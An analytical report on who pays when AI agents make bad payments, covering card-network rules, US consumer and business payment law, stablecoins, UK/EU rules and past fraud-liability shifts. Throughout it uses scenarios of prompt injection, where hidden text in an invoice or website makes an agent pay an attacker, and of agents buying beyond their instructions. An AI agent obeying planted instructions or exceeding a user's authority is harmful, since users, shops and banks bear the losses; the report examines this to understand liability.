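Rule 4.1.23.10 makes the cardholder responsible for whatever a registered agent provider does. TinyFish quotes the wording, "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", and adds that the user has to acknowledge this responsibility.

On its face, the rule leaves the user whose television went to the attacker with the $500 loss. Her platform may have broken Visa's requirement to stay within her criteria, and Visa can disqualify an agent provider from its programme, but the rule doesn't shift the loss to the platform.

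The rule probably has less effect than its wording suggests. Visa says its rulebook governs the financial institutions in its system, and the public edition omits some proprietary and security details. Issuers can cite the rule to reject fraud claims about agents, and merchants can cite it to contest them. But the rule contains no procedure for such disputes, and Visa has not explained how much weight issuers should give it.

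A private card network also cannot take away rights that federal law gives to cardholders. If a thief takes over the user's account with the platform, Regulation Z still limits her loss to $50, even if the network's rulebook assigns her more. For an ordinary prompt injection, the rulebook and the regulation may well give the same result, since both could treat the agent as acting for her. If the rulebook treats the purchase as her own, she keeps the rights she would have had buying the television herself, including the right to complain if it arrives broken.

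Witherspoon and colleagues see a more general tension between Visa, which now recognises agent providers as intermediaries in a sale, and most consumer law, which still assumes that the merchant and the consumer deal directly with each other.

### A misread instruction

Now suppose that an agent nobody has attacked buys a television whose picture lags too much for games. The set arrives on time and matches its listing. The user admits that her agent ordered it but says it is not what she asked for.

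Regulation Z gives a cardholder a separate right that does not depend on whether the agent had authority to make the purchase. She can dispute a charge for goods that she did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. She has to write to the bank within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge, and the bank must finish its investigation within two billing cycles, up to a maximum of 90 days. She can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime.

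Her complaint may not qualify. The shop agreed to deliver the television in the listing, and it did. A buyer can normally reject goods that do not match the order, but this television differs only from what she told her agent, in a conversation the shop never saw.

Goodwin's lawyers nevertheless expect merchants to bear the loss from such disputes in practice. The merchant needs to show that the order matched both the listing and the user's instructions, but the platform holds those instructions. TinyFish similarly notes that the 120-day order confirmation preserves what the agent bought but not how it interpreted the request or why it chose that product.

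Even a full record may not settle a dispute, because nobody can write down every condition. Goodwin imagines an agent that books a connecting flight that meets every condition its user specified, but leaves her one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. She never said that she wanted to be able to catch the second flight, but most people would think she didn't have to.

If the shop wins the dispute over the television, the user keeps a $500 set that is worth perhaps $300 to her, so she loses $200. If the shop loses and gets the set back, it pays the $25 fee and loses perhaps another $100 on shipping and reselling the opened set at a discount. An ordinary return would avoid the fee, if the shop accepts returns.

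She could also bring a claim against the platform. Goodwin considers this the real legal risk in agent payments, since a user may claim that the platform broke its contract or exceeded the authority she gave it. The statutes have no rule for deciding such claims, so the result would depend on what she told the agent, how it interpreted her instructions and what records survive. But few people will go to court over $200. The risk is probably greater for expensive purchases, or when the same mistake affects thousands of users.

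Worldpay reaches much the same view from the payment industry's side in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*. How the merchant, issuer and agent platform split losses remains largely unresolved when a dispute goes beyond straightforward fraud.

### Buyer's regret

In the last case, the agent buys an excellent television, but a month later the user decides she would rather have the money. The shop no longer accepts returns. She can tell the bank that she never approved the purchase or that the television was not as agreed. Goodwin's lawyers call the second claim "buyer's remorse dressed up as a Regulation Z dispute".

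She ought to lose, but the shop may struggle to prove its case. Merchants normally answer such claims with the buyer's device, internet address and browsing history, to show that she visited the site and chose the product. When an agent shops for her, the device and address belong to the platform, and there may be little browsing to show. Chargeflow adds that some of these customers will honestly not recognise a charge for something their agent bought.

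Visa's Compelling Evidence 3.0 programme addresses false fraud claims by identifying purchases that the cardholder took part in. In October 2025 Visa began automatically qualifying US purchases for the programme when they go through its authentication service. Purchases that an agent cannot get through authentication would not qualify automatically. A record that the user approved a particular television at a particular price with a fingerprint would be much stronger evidence than a browsing history, if the shop can obtain it.

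If the shop cannot prove its case, the user keeps both the television and the $500, and the shop loses $475.

| Case | If her claim succeeds | If her claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agent, television sent to the attacker | Shop loses $475, or issuer loses $500 if the payment was authenticated | Cardholder loses $500 |
| Misread instruction, television returned to the shop if she wins | Shop loses about $125 | Cardholder loses about $200 |
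| Buyer's regret, television kept | Shop loses $475, or issuer loses $500 if she claims fraud and the payment was authenticated | Cardholder pays for what she ordered |

The platform might have to give back its $10 commission. Otherwise the card rules leave it out of every outcome in the table.

### Mastercard and American Express

FBT Gibbons found that Mastercard's public processing rules contain nothing about agents. Mastercard deals with them through its Agent Pay programme, which issues tokens tied to a registered agent and, before the sale, records what the buyer meant to buy. That record could be useful evidence in all three cases, but it does not determine who pays, so banks have to work that out from rules written for human shoppers.

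American Express starts from the opposite position to Visa's. In April it promised to cover registered agents' mistakes under what it calls Agent Purchase Protection. The user with the unsuitable television might therefore get her money back if she paid with an American Express card, but have to keep the television if she paid with a Visa card. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) quotes American Express's Luke Gebb calling Wallet the first integration with the company's agent programme, so Wallet users may already have different protection depending on which card they add.

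Chargeflow notes that the announcement does not explain what happens to merchants. American Express might absorb the cost, take it from the shop or try to recover it from the platform. A promise to cover "mistakes" also leaves room for argument about whether a hijacked agent has made one. (The promise might make cardholders and platforms less careful, which is a question about guarantees in general.)

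### The terms of ChatGPT Wallet

Under OpenAI's terms for Wallet, as Chargeflow summarises them, OpenAI is not the merchant and neither decides nor pays for refunds and chargebacks unless the law requires it to. It may share its records of a purchase. *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, reports from OpenAI's help pages that the merchant handles refunds and cancellations and the card issuer handles disputes.

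The same post says that Wallet accepts only credit cards issued in the United States. Its users are therefore covered by Regulation Z, which gives them more room to dispute an agent's purchase than the rules for debit cards and bank transfers do.

A user's approval in Wallet covers only the merchant, items, amount and delivery details shown on the screen. If any of these changes in an important way, Wallet has to ask her again. This would help in the hijacking case, because she could see the attacker's address on the screen. But if she taps "approve" without reading it, OpenAI has a record that she agreed to send a television to a stranger, which makes her claim that she did not authorise the payment much weaker.

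The approval screen reduces losses but also shifts some of the remaining ones to the user. That is fair enough when the screen shows her what is wrong, but less fair when the price and address it shows are correct and the television itself is unsuitable.

### Who paid for debit-card fraud in 2023

Nobody has published figures on who pays when agents' purchases go wrong, but the Federal Reserve has measured who pays for debit card fraud. In 2023, fraud losses came to $17.60 for every $10,000 spent.

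| Party | Share of fraud losses | Loss per $10,000 spent |
|---|---|---|
| Merchants | 49.9% | $8.78 |
| Issuers | 28.3% | $4.98 |
| Cardholders | 21.8% | $3.84 |

In 2011, cardholders bore less than 1.8% of the losses, so their share has risen about twelvefold. Debit cards come under a different regulation from credit cards, and these figures cover all kinds of fraud, almost none of which involved an AI agent, so they are a poor guide to how much agents will lose. But they show that cardholders can bear a substantial part of the losses even when they are promised protection from fraud.

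The Federal Reserve divides the losses among the three parties to a card payment. When an agent makes the purchase, a fourth firm chooses the product and fills in the order, but the figures have no category for that firm.

### Limits on a merchant's dispute rate

Visa and Mastercard also set limits on merchants' disputes. Each month, Visa divides the total number of a merchant's fraud reports and disputes by the merchant's online Visa sales. Since April 2026, the standard limit in the United States, Canada, the EU and the Asia-Pacific region has been 1.5% for merchants with at least 1,500 reports and disputes a month. Mastercard's programme covers merchants whose chargebacks reach both 100 a month and 1.5% of the previous month's payments. Goodwin warns that merchants with high chargeback rates risk penalties from their processors and acquirers, or losing the ability to take cards.

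Suppose a shop has 120,000 online Visa sales a month and a dispute rate of 0.6%. That is 720 disputes a month, and the limit is 1,800. If agents come to place a fifth of the shop's orders, and human buyers keep disputing 0.6% of theirs, the shop reaches the limit when customers dispute 5.1% of the agents' orders. That rate seems high but possible, since about 23% of all runs in Visa's own shopping test ended in a purchase even though the model had failed the task.

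The limit on disputes can make one more dispute cost a shop far more than the sale. If the shop is 100 disputes over the limit and expects to pay $20,000 a month in penalties and lost business, avoiding those 100 disputes is worth $200 each, on top of their direct cost. Insurance does not remove this cost, because a dispute still counts toward the limit even if a vendor's guarantee has repaid the shop.

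Such a penalty gives the shop a strong reason to act, but its response may not make the agent more robust. The cheapest option might be to refund anyone who complains, including users who merely regret a purchase, or the shop can refuse orders from agents. Shops well below the limit have no extra incentive, and small shops may never reach Visa's limit. A shop with 10,000 sales a month would need a dispute rate of 15% to reach 1,500 disputes. Mastercard's threshold can apply to much smaller shops.

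These limits apply to each merchant's disputes, so a careless platform is easy to miss. If one platform's agents place 1% of the orders at each of a thousand shops, and customers dispute 5% of those orders, each shop's dispute rate rises only from 0.6% to about 0.64%, which gives no shop much reason to investigate. Visa could see the pattern across all of them, since it registers the agents and issues their tokens. Its power to disqualify a provider is the closest thing to a dispute limit for platforms.

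### The platform's share

Under the card rules, the platform loses at most its $10 commission, or 2% of the purchase, on the $500 television that went to the attacker. It also loses future profit if angry customers leave, assumed earlier to be $150 each. If one in ten leaves, the platform's share rises to 5%, which is still too low for it to buy any protection in the $16 million example. If one in five leaves, the share is 8% and the platform spends about $130,000 on protection instead of $3 million.

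Real platforms have some reason to prevent losses that others would bear. OpenAI requires a security check for every purchase in Wallet, although the card rules would leave most of the losses with others. It needs the cooperation of banks and card networks, and it is trying to win over a public that mostly does not trust AI with payments. A platform that ignores Visa's requirements risks fines and disqualification. It may also face claims from its users, particularly if regulators side with them. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney said in November that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions.

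The shops that pay for bad purchases can also put pressure on the platform. A retailer with $10 million of agent sales a year brings the platform $200,000 in commission, so the platform has some reason to take seriously a threat to block its agents. Goodwin expects large merchants to use this leverage to negotiate contracts that make the platform bear the risk of disputes over an agent's authority. A small shop that sells ten televisions a year through the same agent has no such leverage and will probably have to accept both the orders and the chargebacks.

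## Who pays when there is no chargeback?

A card network can take a disputed payment back from the merchant's bank. When an agent pays directly from a bank account, or with a stablecoin (a digital token whose issuer aims to keep it worth one dollar), usually nobody can do this. Who bears the loss then depends on which law covers the payment and what the user has signed.

Suppose a user gives an agent access to her bank account so it can pay her bills. In one case, an attacker sends her an invoice containing a hidden instruction, and the agent pays the attacker $1,000. In another, the agent pays a plumber's $1,000 bill twice, with no attacker involved.

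### Regulation E and its access exception

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation E, which covers most electronic payments from an American consumer's bank account. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Issues Compliance Aid on Electronic Fund Transfers* (2025), a summary of the bureau's guidance, lists debit card purchases and person-to-person payments among the covered transfers.

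A consumer loses little if a transfer was unauthorised and she reports it quickly. If someone stole her card or password, she owes at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of finding out, and generally at most $500 if she takes longer. If the thief used neither, she owes nothing as long as she reports the transfer within 60 days of the statement that shows it. Carelessness, such as writing her PIN on her card, does not raise these limits. In court, the bank has to prove that she authorised the transfer.

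Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and she got no benefit from it. This definition protects consumers more than the credit-card rule, under which apparent authority is enough to make a charge authorised, but it excludes transfers made by anyone to whom the consumer gave her card or login. If she lends her debit card to her nephew to buy $30 of groceries and he withdraws $400, she bears the whole $400. The exclusion ends once she tells the bank that he may no longer use the account.

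Regulation E also gives her no right to dispute goods that were not as agreed. Card networks allow chargebacks on debit cards, so she may still be able to reverse a debit purchase, but she has no such option for a bank transfer.

### Two readings of a hijacked agent

The user gave the agent her login, and the agent sent the $1,000. On what might be called the access reading, those two facts make the transfer authorised. Goodwin takes this view, arguing that the law presumes a transfer is authorised once the consumer has given an agent credentials to make payments, even if the agent goes beyond what she intended. On this reading, it makes no difference that somebody tricked the agent. If a con artist persuades the nephew to withdraw $1,000, the nephew has still made the withdrawal with a card his aunt gave him.

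The takeover reading treats the attacker as the person who started the transfer. The user never gave the attacker access, and the official commentary on Regulation E says a transfer is unauthorised if the person who made it got the card or login through fraud or robbery. CFPB staff have applied this to cases where fraudsters tricked people into revealing their login details. Similarly, if a virus on the user's laptop changed the payee on a bank payment, most people would say the criminal behind the virus made the payment, even though the laptop and login were the user's.

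The question is whether a hidden instruction is more like persuading a helper or taking over a machine. Chargeflow notes that Regulation E does not specify whether an AI agent counts as a person with authority to transfer funds. If the agent is only a tool, the exception for a person with access seems not to apply, which helps the consumer. But a bank could reply that the consumer made the payment herself, using her own tool.

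For an ordinary prompt injection, the access reading probably fits the wording better, because the attacker never held her login and only wrote text that the agent followed. The takeover reading fits the rule's purpose better, since she could not have withdrawn the agent's permission in the seconds between the attack and the payment. The takeover reading becomes much stronger if the attacker steals logins from the platform's servers and makes the transfers directly.

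Others are less confident than Goodwin. CBA, a trade group for American retail banks, says it is unclear how the existing consumer rules apply to agent payments. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns banks that they may be taking on the losses from agents' mistakes without realizing it.

That warning rests partly on a separate list of errors that banks have to correct, which includes "incorrect" transfers as well as unauthorised ones. The plumber's second $1,000 probably doesn't count as incorrect, because the bank sent the amount requested to the payee the agent named. The user will have to ask the plumber for the money. An honest plumber will return it, and she can sue one who refuses. An attacker who received $1,000 would ignore her request.

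### Banks put the risk on the customer

Banks have acted before any court has chosen between these readings. CBS News reported in October that banks had detected personal AI agents operating in customers' accounts (*AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, 2026). Over the following weeks, several of the largest American banks tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants, according to Colliander (2026) in *Bankerna*.

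The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) made customers responsible for transactions by people they had appointed to use their accounts, "including those you did not want or intend". Those people had to enrol with the bank and get their own usernames, which an outside AI agent would not normally do. *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (Wells Fargo, 2026) announced new terms from 24 November, under which the bank may treat requests through an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. As quoted in Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026), the new section counts such transactions as authorised "without further verification".

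Citi has gone further. Its revised terms make customers responsible even if someone hacks their agent, according to 송 (2026) in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*. 송 names JPMorgan, Bank of America, PNC and Citizens among the banks that had also acted.

Like Visa's rule, these terms cannot override federal law, here the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, on which Regulation E is based. Wells Fargo acknowledged this in the May version of its agreement by making customers solely responsible "unless prohibited by applicable law". If the takeover reading is correct, Citi's clause about hacking has no force against a consumer with a Regulation E claim. The clause may still save the bank money, because some customers will read it and never complain, and in a doubtful case the bank can cite it as evidence that the customer gave the agent authority.

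Some banks prefer to restrict or block agents. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Citi does not let outside agents log in or make transactions, though customers can share read-only data with certain providers. Bank of America is limiting agents' access until it can establish who is liable for the payments they authorise, and it wants a person to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan said it would block agents.

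One would expect this from a firm that might have to pay for failures it cannot prevent. PYMNTS noted in its report on the Clearing House's annual conference that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the customer authorised. Banks have another motive besides fear of fraud. According to Albu, they have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into accounts that pay more interest, which would give a bank a reason to block even a perfectly robust agent.

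### What American regulators have decided

As of late 2026, no federal regulator had chosen between the two readings. In November, Chargeflow found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that the federal banking agencies placed agentic AI outside their guidance during the year, while state attorneys general asked Congress to move in the opposite direction.

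The banks' new terms may force regulators or courts to decide who pays. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that regulators were examining whether the banks' liability policies treat customers unfairly. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reported that lawyers expected lawsuits that would test the limits of consumer protection law.

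Regulation E might also apply to the agent platform. Its definition of a financial institution includes a firm that does not hold a consumer's account but provides a means of access to it and agrees to provide transfer services. A platform that fits this definition would have to investigate and correct unauthorised transfers itself. It is also unclear whether a platform that offers a bill-paying agent fits. The answer may affect the incentive to build a robust agent more than the dispute between customers and banks does, because a bank can block a suspicious payment but only the platform can change how the agent reads an invoice.

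### Business payments under Article 4A

Regulation E protects only consumers. If the agent works for a business, its bank transfers generally come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every American state has adopted in nearly identical form. Under Article 4A, who bears the loss depends mainly on whether the bank followed an agreed procedure.

The business and its bank agree on how the bank will check that a payment order is genuine, perhaps with a password, a code from a device and a call-back for large sums. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the order binds the business even if nobody there authorised it. A court decides whether the procedure is reasonable by considering the size and frequency of the business's usual payments, the other procedures the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use.

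Suppose a manufacturer gives its purchasing agent the password and code device for its bank account. A hidden instruction on a supplier's website makes the agent order a $1,000 transfer to an attacker. The bank receives the right password and code, so the manufacturer bears the loss.

Article 4A has an exception that lets a business get its money back if it proves that the order came neither from someone it had trusted with payments nor from someone who got into its systems or obtained the security details from a source it controlled. This protects a business when the leak came from the bank's side, but it is unlikely to help when an agent is hijacked, because the agent is on the business's side and holds credentials that the business gave it. The business could argue that software is not "someone" and that an attacker who plants text on a website has not got into anybody's systems, but it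 would have to prove its case.

The business can protect itself by giving the bank written limits, such as no transfers above $5,000 and none to payees outside an approved list. If the bank agrees to them and then accepts an order that breaks them, it cannot rely on the security procedure to make the business pay. Limits set with the bank are better than the same limits in the agent's instructions, because the bank can still enforce them if an attacker fools the agent.

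An agent that pays a supplier's $1,000 invoice twice costs the business $1,000 unless the supplier returns the extra payment. Under Article 4A, the bank bears that loss only if it had agreed with the business on a procedure for catching mistakes, such as a check for duplicate payments, and then failed to follow it.

Compared with the consumer rules, this leaves little doubt that the firm deploying the agent bears nearly the whole loss. It therefore has the same incentive as the firm that paid for everything in the $16 million example. Firms that use agents to pay their own bills should thus invest more in robustness than platforms that provide agents for other people's payments.

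Consumers can also fall under Article 4A when they send a wire, as people often do for a house deposit. Goodwin places all wire transfers under Article 4A. Gygi (2025), in the *Fordham Law Review*, argues that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act should still cover the parts of the process that are not themselves wire transfers, and that courts should treat the CFPB's view that it does as binding. Which view courts adopt could determine whether a user whose agent wired $50,000 to an attacker has any claim under consumer law.

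### Stablecoins and x402

The US company Coinbase introduced x402 in 2025 as a way for software to pay for things on the web. It uses the web status code 402, which engineers had reserved decades earlier for "payment required" but hardly anyone had used.

1. The agent asks a website for something, such as a weather forecast or a page of market data.
2. The site replies with code 402, a price and an address for payment.
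3. The agent's wallet signs permission to move that amount to that address within a short time.
4. The agent repeats its request with the signature attached.
5. The site, or a payment company working for it, checks the signature and sends the transfer to a blockchain, a shared public record of payments.
6. The site delivers the data.

This takes seconds. As with signed card orders, the signature limits what the site can take, but a hidden instruction can still lead the agent to sign a $1,000 payment. The protocol has no step for disputes, and a seller has to send a new payment to give a refund.

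Doing without chargebacks makes sense for very small purchases, but much less for a television. At four cents a forecast, a $25 dispute fee would cost as much as 625 forecasts, so no seller could afford to offer chargebacks.

An issuer's power to freeze coins is only a partial substitute for a chargeback. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, can block an address so that the coins there cannot move. This helps when a thief leaves a large sum in one place, but it does not return the coins to the victim. Circle also normally wants a legal reason, such as a court order or a police request, and for a $1,000 theft, getting one may cost more than the loss. A thief can swap the coins for another currency within minutes, leaving nothing at the original address to freeze. Tether, a rival issuer, can destroy frozen coins and create replacements for the victim, which is closer to a reversal, but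 this too works only if the coins are still at the address.

Freezing helps even less with mistakes. If the agent pays an honest website twice, no crime has taken place, so the issuer has no reason to intervene.

American consumer law might help someone who keeps stablecoins with a company, but its reach is uncertain. In 2023 a federal court in New York accepted that cryptocurrency could count as "funds" under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. In January 2025 the CFPB proposed a similar reading that would have covered stablecoins, then withdrew it in May. If the user controls the wallet herself, no bank or other company holds her account, so she can't claim a refund from one.

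The owner's best protection is therefore to keep little money in the wallet, which caps spending. If the platform refills the wallet automatically, the refill limit matters more than the balance.

### Payments without valid consent in the UK and the EU

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way she had agreed with her bank. Otherwise, the bank generally has to refund her by the end of the next business day. She may have to bear up to £35 of the loss if someone misused her card or login, and she bears the whole loss if she acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent in protecting them. The EU rules have the same structure, with a limit of €50 instead of £35.

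Deciding what the user consented to is the hard part. Malcolm Dowden of Pinsent Masons sees the core issue as when an agent's payment exceeds the authority the payer gave, whether because the agent made something up or went too far in pursuing its goal. The answer depends on how the rules on consent, compliance with the bank's terms and liability for unauthorised payments interact.

Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* gives the example of an agent with a standing instruction to pay every supplier invoice that matches an approved purchase order. If a hidden instruction makes it pay an invoice with no matching order, the payment seems to fall outside what the payer agreed to. An instruction to "pay my bills" is much vaguer, and the bank could argue that it covered anything the agent treated as a bill.

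An agent error could count as a payment without consent for the same reason. In the US, Regulation E makes a consumer bear the loss when her helper exceeds his authority. UK law has no exception worded quite that way, so the user whose agent paid the plumber twice may have a better claim there. But the bank can argue that the agent used a login she had given it, in a way the bank had agreed to accept. It may also argue that giving her password to an unapproved agent was grossly negligent.

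UK and EU law also requires banks to check most electronic payments with two independent factors, such as a password and a fingerprint. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) notes that the rules do not explicitly provide for a payer that is not human. One solution is for the user to pass the check once and for the agent to carry proof of it in a token limited in time and scope. A bank that skips a required check generally has to cover an unauthorised payment in full unless the customer acted fraudulently, so it has a strong reason to refuse agents whose tokens it does not trust.

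UK and EU law could also make the agent platform pay. Some firms are licensed to start payments from customers' bank accounts, which is known as payment initiation. If such a firm is responsible for an unauthorised payment, the bank refunds the customer first and can then recover the money from the firm. The firm has to prove that nothing went wrong in its part of the process. If a shopping agent's platform were such a firm, its share of the loss could rise from almost nothing to nearly 100%, though it is uncertain whether an agent following a hidden instruction would count as a fault in the payment service.

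Platforms therefore have a reason to avoid being payment firms, and regulators have a reason to check whether they are. In November 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority updated its guidance for agent products that may be offering regulated financial services, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Warns Companies Against Unregulated Agentic Activity* (2026).

The UK government may change the rules. HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) acknowledges that the regulations predate modern AI, and asks whether their rules on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. Buckingham Capital Consulting's *UK Payment Services Regulation 2026* (2026) reports that the consultation closed on 6 October and that nothing had yet changed for firms. Freshfields suggests that, without guidance, regulators might borrow from the UK scheme that makes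 banks reimburse scam victims, though only by analogy.

Stablecoins are outside these protections for now. HM Treasury says that UK law does not yet regulate them for payment transactions, and it plans to regulate only those issued in the UK or in countries whose rules it recognises. A user whose agent pays with a stablecoin issued elsewhere could still have no right to a refund from a payment firm.

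### Who bears a $1,000 loss

The table assumes that the user reports the loss promptly, that money taken by an attacker cannot be recovered, and that after an agent error the payee does not return the money voluntarily. It leaves out claims against the platform for breach of contract.

| Route | Hijacked agent | Agent error | How firm the answer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit card | Shop or card issuer if the bank accepts a fraud claim, otherwise the cardholder | Cardholder, or the shop if it loses a dispute | Uncertain for hijacking, and errors depend on the evidence |
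| US consumer debit card | Consumer on the access reading; on the takeover reading, the bank or shop bears at least $950 | Consumer, unless a chargeback succeeds | Unsettled for hijacking, fairly firm for errors |
| US consumer bank transfer | Consumer on the access reading; on the takeover reading, the bank bears at least $950 | Consumer | Unsettled for hijacking, fairly firm for errors |
| US business bank transfer | Business, if the bank followed a reasonable agreed procedure | Business, unless the bank skipped an agreed check for errors | Firm, though courts have yet to test it on AI agents |
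| Stablecoin, including x402, from the user's own wallet | Wallet owner | Wallet owner | Very firm in practice, because nobody can reverse the payment |
| UK or EU bank transfer | Bank, less up to £35 or €50, if the payer did not consent; otherwise the payer | Payer if her consent covered the payment, possibly the bank if it did not | The refund rule is firm, but what counts as consent through an agent is undecided |

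## What happened to security spending when liability moved in the past?

Hardly any rules yet require agent platforms to pay for bad purchases, so nobody can observe how platforms would respond to one. But courts, card networks and regulators have shifted other fraud losses from one party to another. If the loss-share argument is right, a firm that must start paying for a loss should protect people from it better.

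### Cash machines in America and Britain

*Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) compared how American and British banks treated "phantom withdrawals", which are withdrawals that customers deny making. Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, was not neutral, because he was advising hundreds of customers who were suing British banks. But he had interviewed former bank employees and criminals about how the thefts worked.

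An American bank had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless it could prove that the customer was committing fraud, so the bank usually bore the loss from a theft. In *Judd v Citibank*, the judge would not let the bank rely on a claim that its systems were infallible, because no customer could disprove it. British banks usually left customers with the loss, telling them that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them.

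According to Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), American banks spent less on security than European banks but suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. The loss-share argument predicts less fraud, but it also predicts that American banks would spend more.

British banks had little reason to find out what was going wrong. Anderson estimated that if a bank with 50,000 staff issued cards and PINs through its branches, employees might steal about two sets every working day. The thieves mostly used machines near the victim's home. The banks took this as a sign that the customer had been careless, so the complaints made them more confident in their systems. They also kept no central record of complaints, which would have revealed patterns of fraud. In June 1992 a government minister said that errors affected at most two in three million withdrawals.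 During the lawsuits that figure rose to one in 34,000, and Anderson's guess was one in 10,000.

### Buying evidence instead of security

British banks spent part of their larger security budgets on hardware security modules, which Anderson described as basically a PC in a safe. A module handles PINs so that the bank's programmers never see them. Most American banks handled PINs with ordinary software instead. By late 1990, only 300 of at least 1,000 American processing centres had bought a module.

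Anderson, in *Liability and Computer Security* (1994), concluded that British banks wanted security modules mainly as evidence against customers' claims. In an invented example, a module costs £1 million, prevents £200,000 of theft and helps the bank reject £2 million of claims. If the bank has to refund customers anyway, it gains only £200,000 and does not buy the module. If it can use the module to reject claims, buying it is profitable, so the bank spends more on security even though its customers are hardly any safer.

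In *Security Economics*, Anderson (2012) recalled that the difference in spending still puzzled him in 2000, when the economist Hal Varian suggested moral hazard. The law protected British banks from complaints, so they became lazy and careless. Moral hazard explains the fraud well, but lazy banks should also have spent less on security. Anderson's earlier explanation, that the banks were buying evidence, fits the spending better.

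The comparison has two weaknesses. Anderson gave no security budgets or fraud rates for the two countries, so the claim about spending rests largely on who bought which equipment. The United States also had thousands of small banks, which had less reason to buy an expensive module regardless of who paid for fraud.

British bankers said that refunding everyone who complained would bring an avalanche of false claims. Anderson reported that in the United States, such claims cost the average bank about $15,000 a year. In riskier places such as New York and Los Angeles, banks put cameras on their cash machines to settle disputes. Customers could not have installed the cameras themselves, so it made sense to give banks a reason to do it.

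An agent platform could repeat the British banks' mistake. If users bear the loss from any order they approved, a detailed record of the approval may save the platform more money than a model that is harder to fool. Outsiders could then infer little about how safe its agents are from its security budget.

### Chip cards and the October 2015 liability shift

In October 2015 the American card networks changed who pays when a criminal uses a copied card in a shop. Until then, the issuer normally bore the loss. Afterwards, the shop's side bore it if the real card had a chip but the shop's terminal could not read chips. A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every payment, so anyone who copies it has a working card. A chip produces a new code for each payment, which makes it much harder to copy.

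Suppose a thief copies the stripe of a chip card and buys a $500 television. The issuer used to lose the $500. Under the new rule, the shop loses it if its terminal is old. If a new terminal costs $300 (another invented figure), it pays for itself by preventing one such purchase. Most American shops bought chip terminals over the following years, although a café that sells $4 coffees had less to gain than an electronics shop.

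The results for debit cards were disappointing. In *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (2026), Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed found that from 2015 to 2021, counterfeit fraud fell as a share of in-person spending only on networks such as Star and NYCE, which traditionally ask for a PIN. On networks such as Visa and Mastercard, it didn't fall until the period between 2021 and 2023. The table gives fraud in basis points of in-person spending.

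| Debit-card fraud in shops | Networks such as Visa and Mastercard | Networks such as Star and NYCE |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards, 2021 | 8.9 | 1.7 |
| Counterfeit cards, 2023 | 8.0 | 2.2 |
| Lost or stolen cards, 2023 | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| All in-person fraud, 2023 | 14.2 | 5.1 |

In-person fraud on credit and debit cards combined was 1.0 basis points in Australia and 0.7 in the European Economic Area, so the new rule still left the United States far above both.

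One likely reason is that the change was incomplete. Petrol stations had until April 2021 to upgrade their pumps, and most chip cards still had a magnetic stripe that thieves could copy. A chip does not stop someone from using a stolen card if the shop never asks for a PIN. Fraud with lost and stolen cards rose on both kinds of network throughout the period.

Counterfeit fraud might have grown faster without the liability shift, but nobody can observe that. The rule's effect is also hard to separate from the chip's, since the chip makes counterfeiting harder no matter who bears the loss. The case is fairly clear evidence that shops will buy equipment to avoid a loss, but much weaker evidence that shifting liability reduced fraud.

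### Did card fraud move online?

The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* describes fraud as shifting from shops to remote payments once chip cards arrived. By 2023, remote payments, which are mostly online, accounted for 54% of debit-card fraud losses. Total losses rose from 7.8 basis points of spending in 2011 to 17.6 in 2023.

Some of that increase would have happened even if criminals had not changed their methods, because people moved their shopping online. Remote payments grew from about a fifth of debit spending in 2009 to almost half in 2023. But a dollar spent remotely in 2023 was only moderately more likely to go to a fraudster than a dollar spent in a shop. At 2023 fraud rates for remote and in-shop spending, this shift alone would have raised the overall fraud rate by less than a fifth, but the overall rate more than doubled.

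Criminals moving from shops to websites can explain at most part of the rise in remote fraud. The rate of remote fraud was already rising before October 2015. In-person fraud should also have fallen if criminals had only switched to websites, but it rose from 2015 to 2021 on networks such as Visa and Mastercard.

Issuers' share of all debit-card fraud losses fell from 60% in 2011 to 28% in 2023, yet they spent more per payment on preventing fraud. Total fraud grew so much that their own losses rose slightly, from about 4.7 to 5.0 basis points of card spending. A simple reading of the loss-share argument would predict less spending on prevention, but a firm that bears a smaller share of a larger loss can have as much reason to protect itself as before.

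### Britain makes banks refund scam victims

In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal persuades someone to send a bank transfer, perhaps by posing as their builder and giving them new account details. This is probably the closest human equivalent of prompt injection, because the login and the payer are genuine and only the reason for the payment is false.

Until October 2024, British banks refunded fraud victims under a voluntary code. In 2023, firms that had signed it refunded 68% of the money their customers lost. Firms that had not signed refunded 17%, excluding one bank with its own refund guarantee. The bank that received the money generally paid nothing, although the criminal was its customer.

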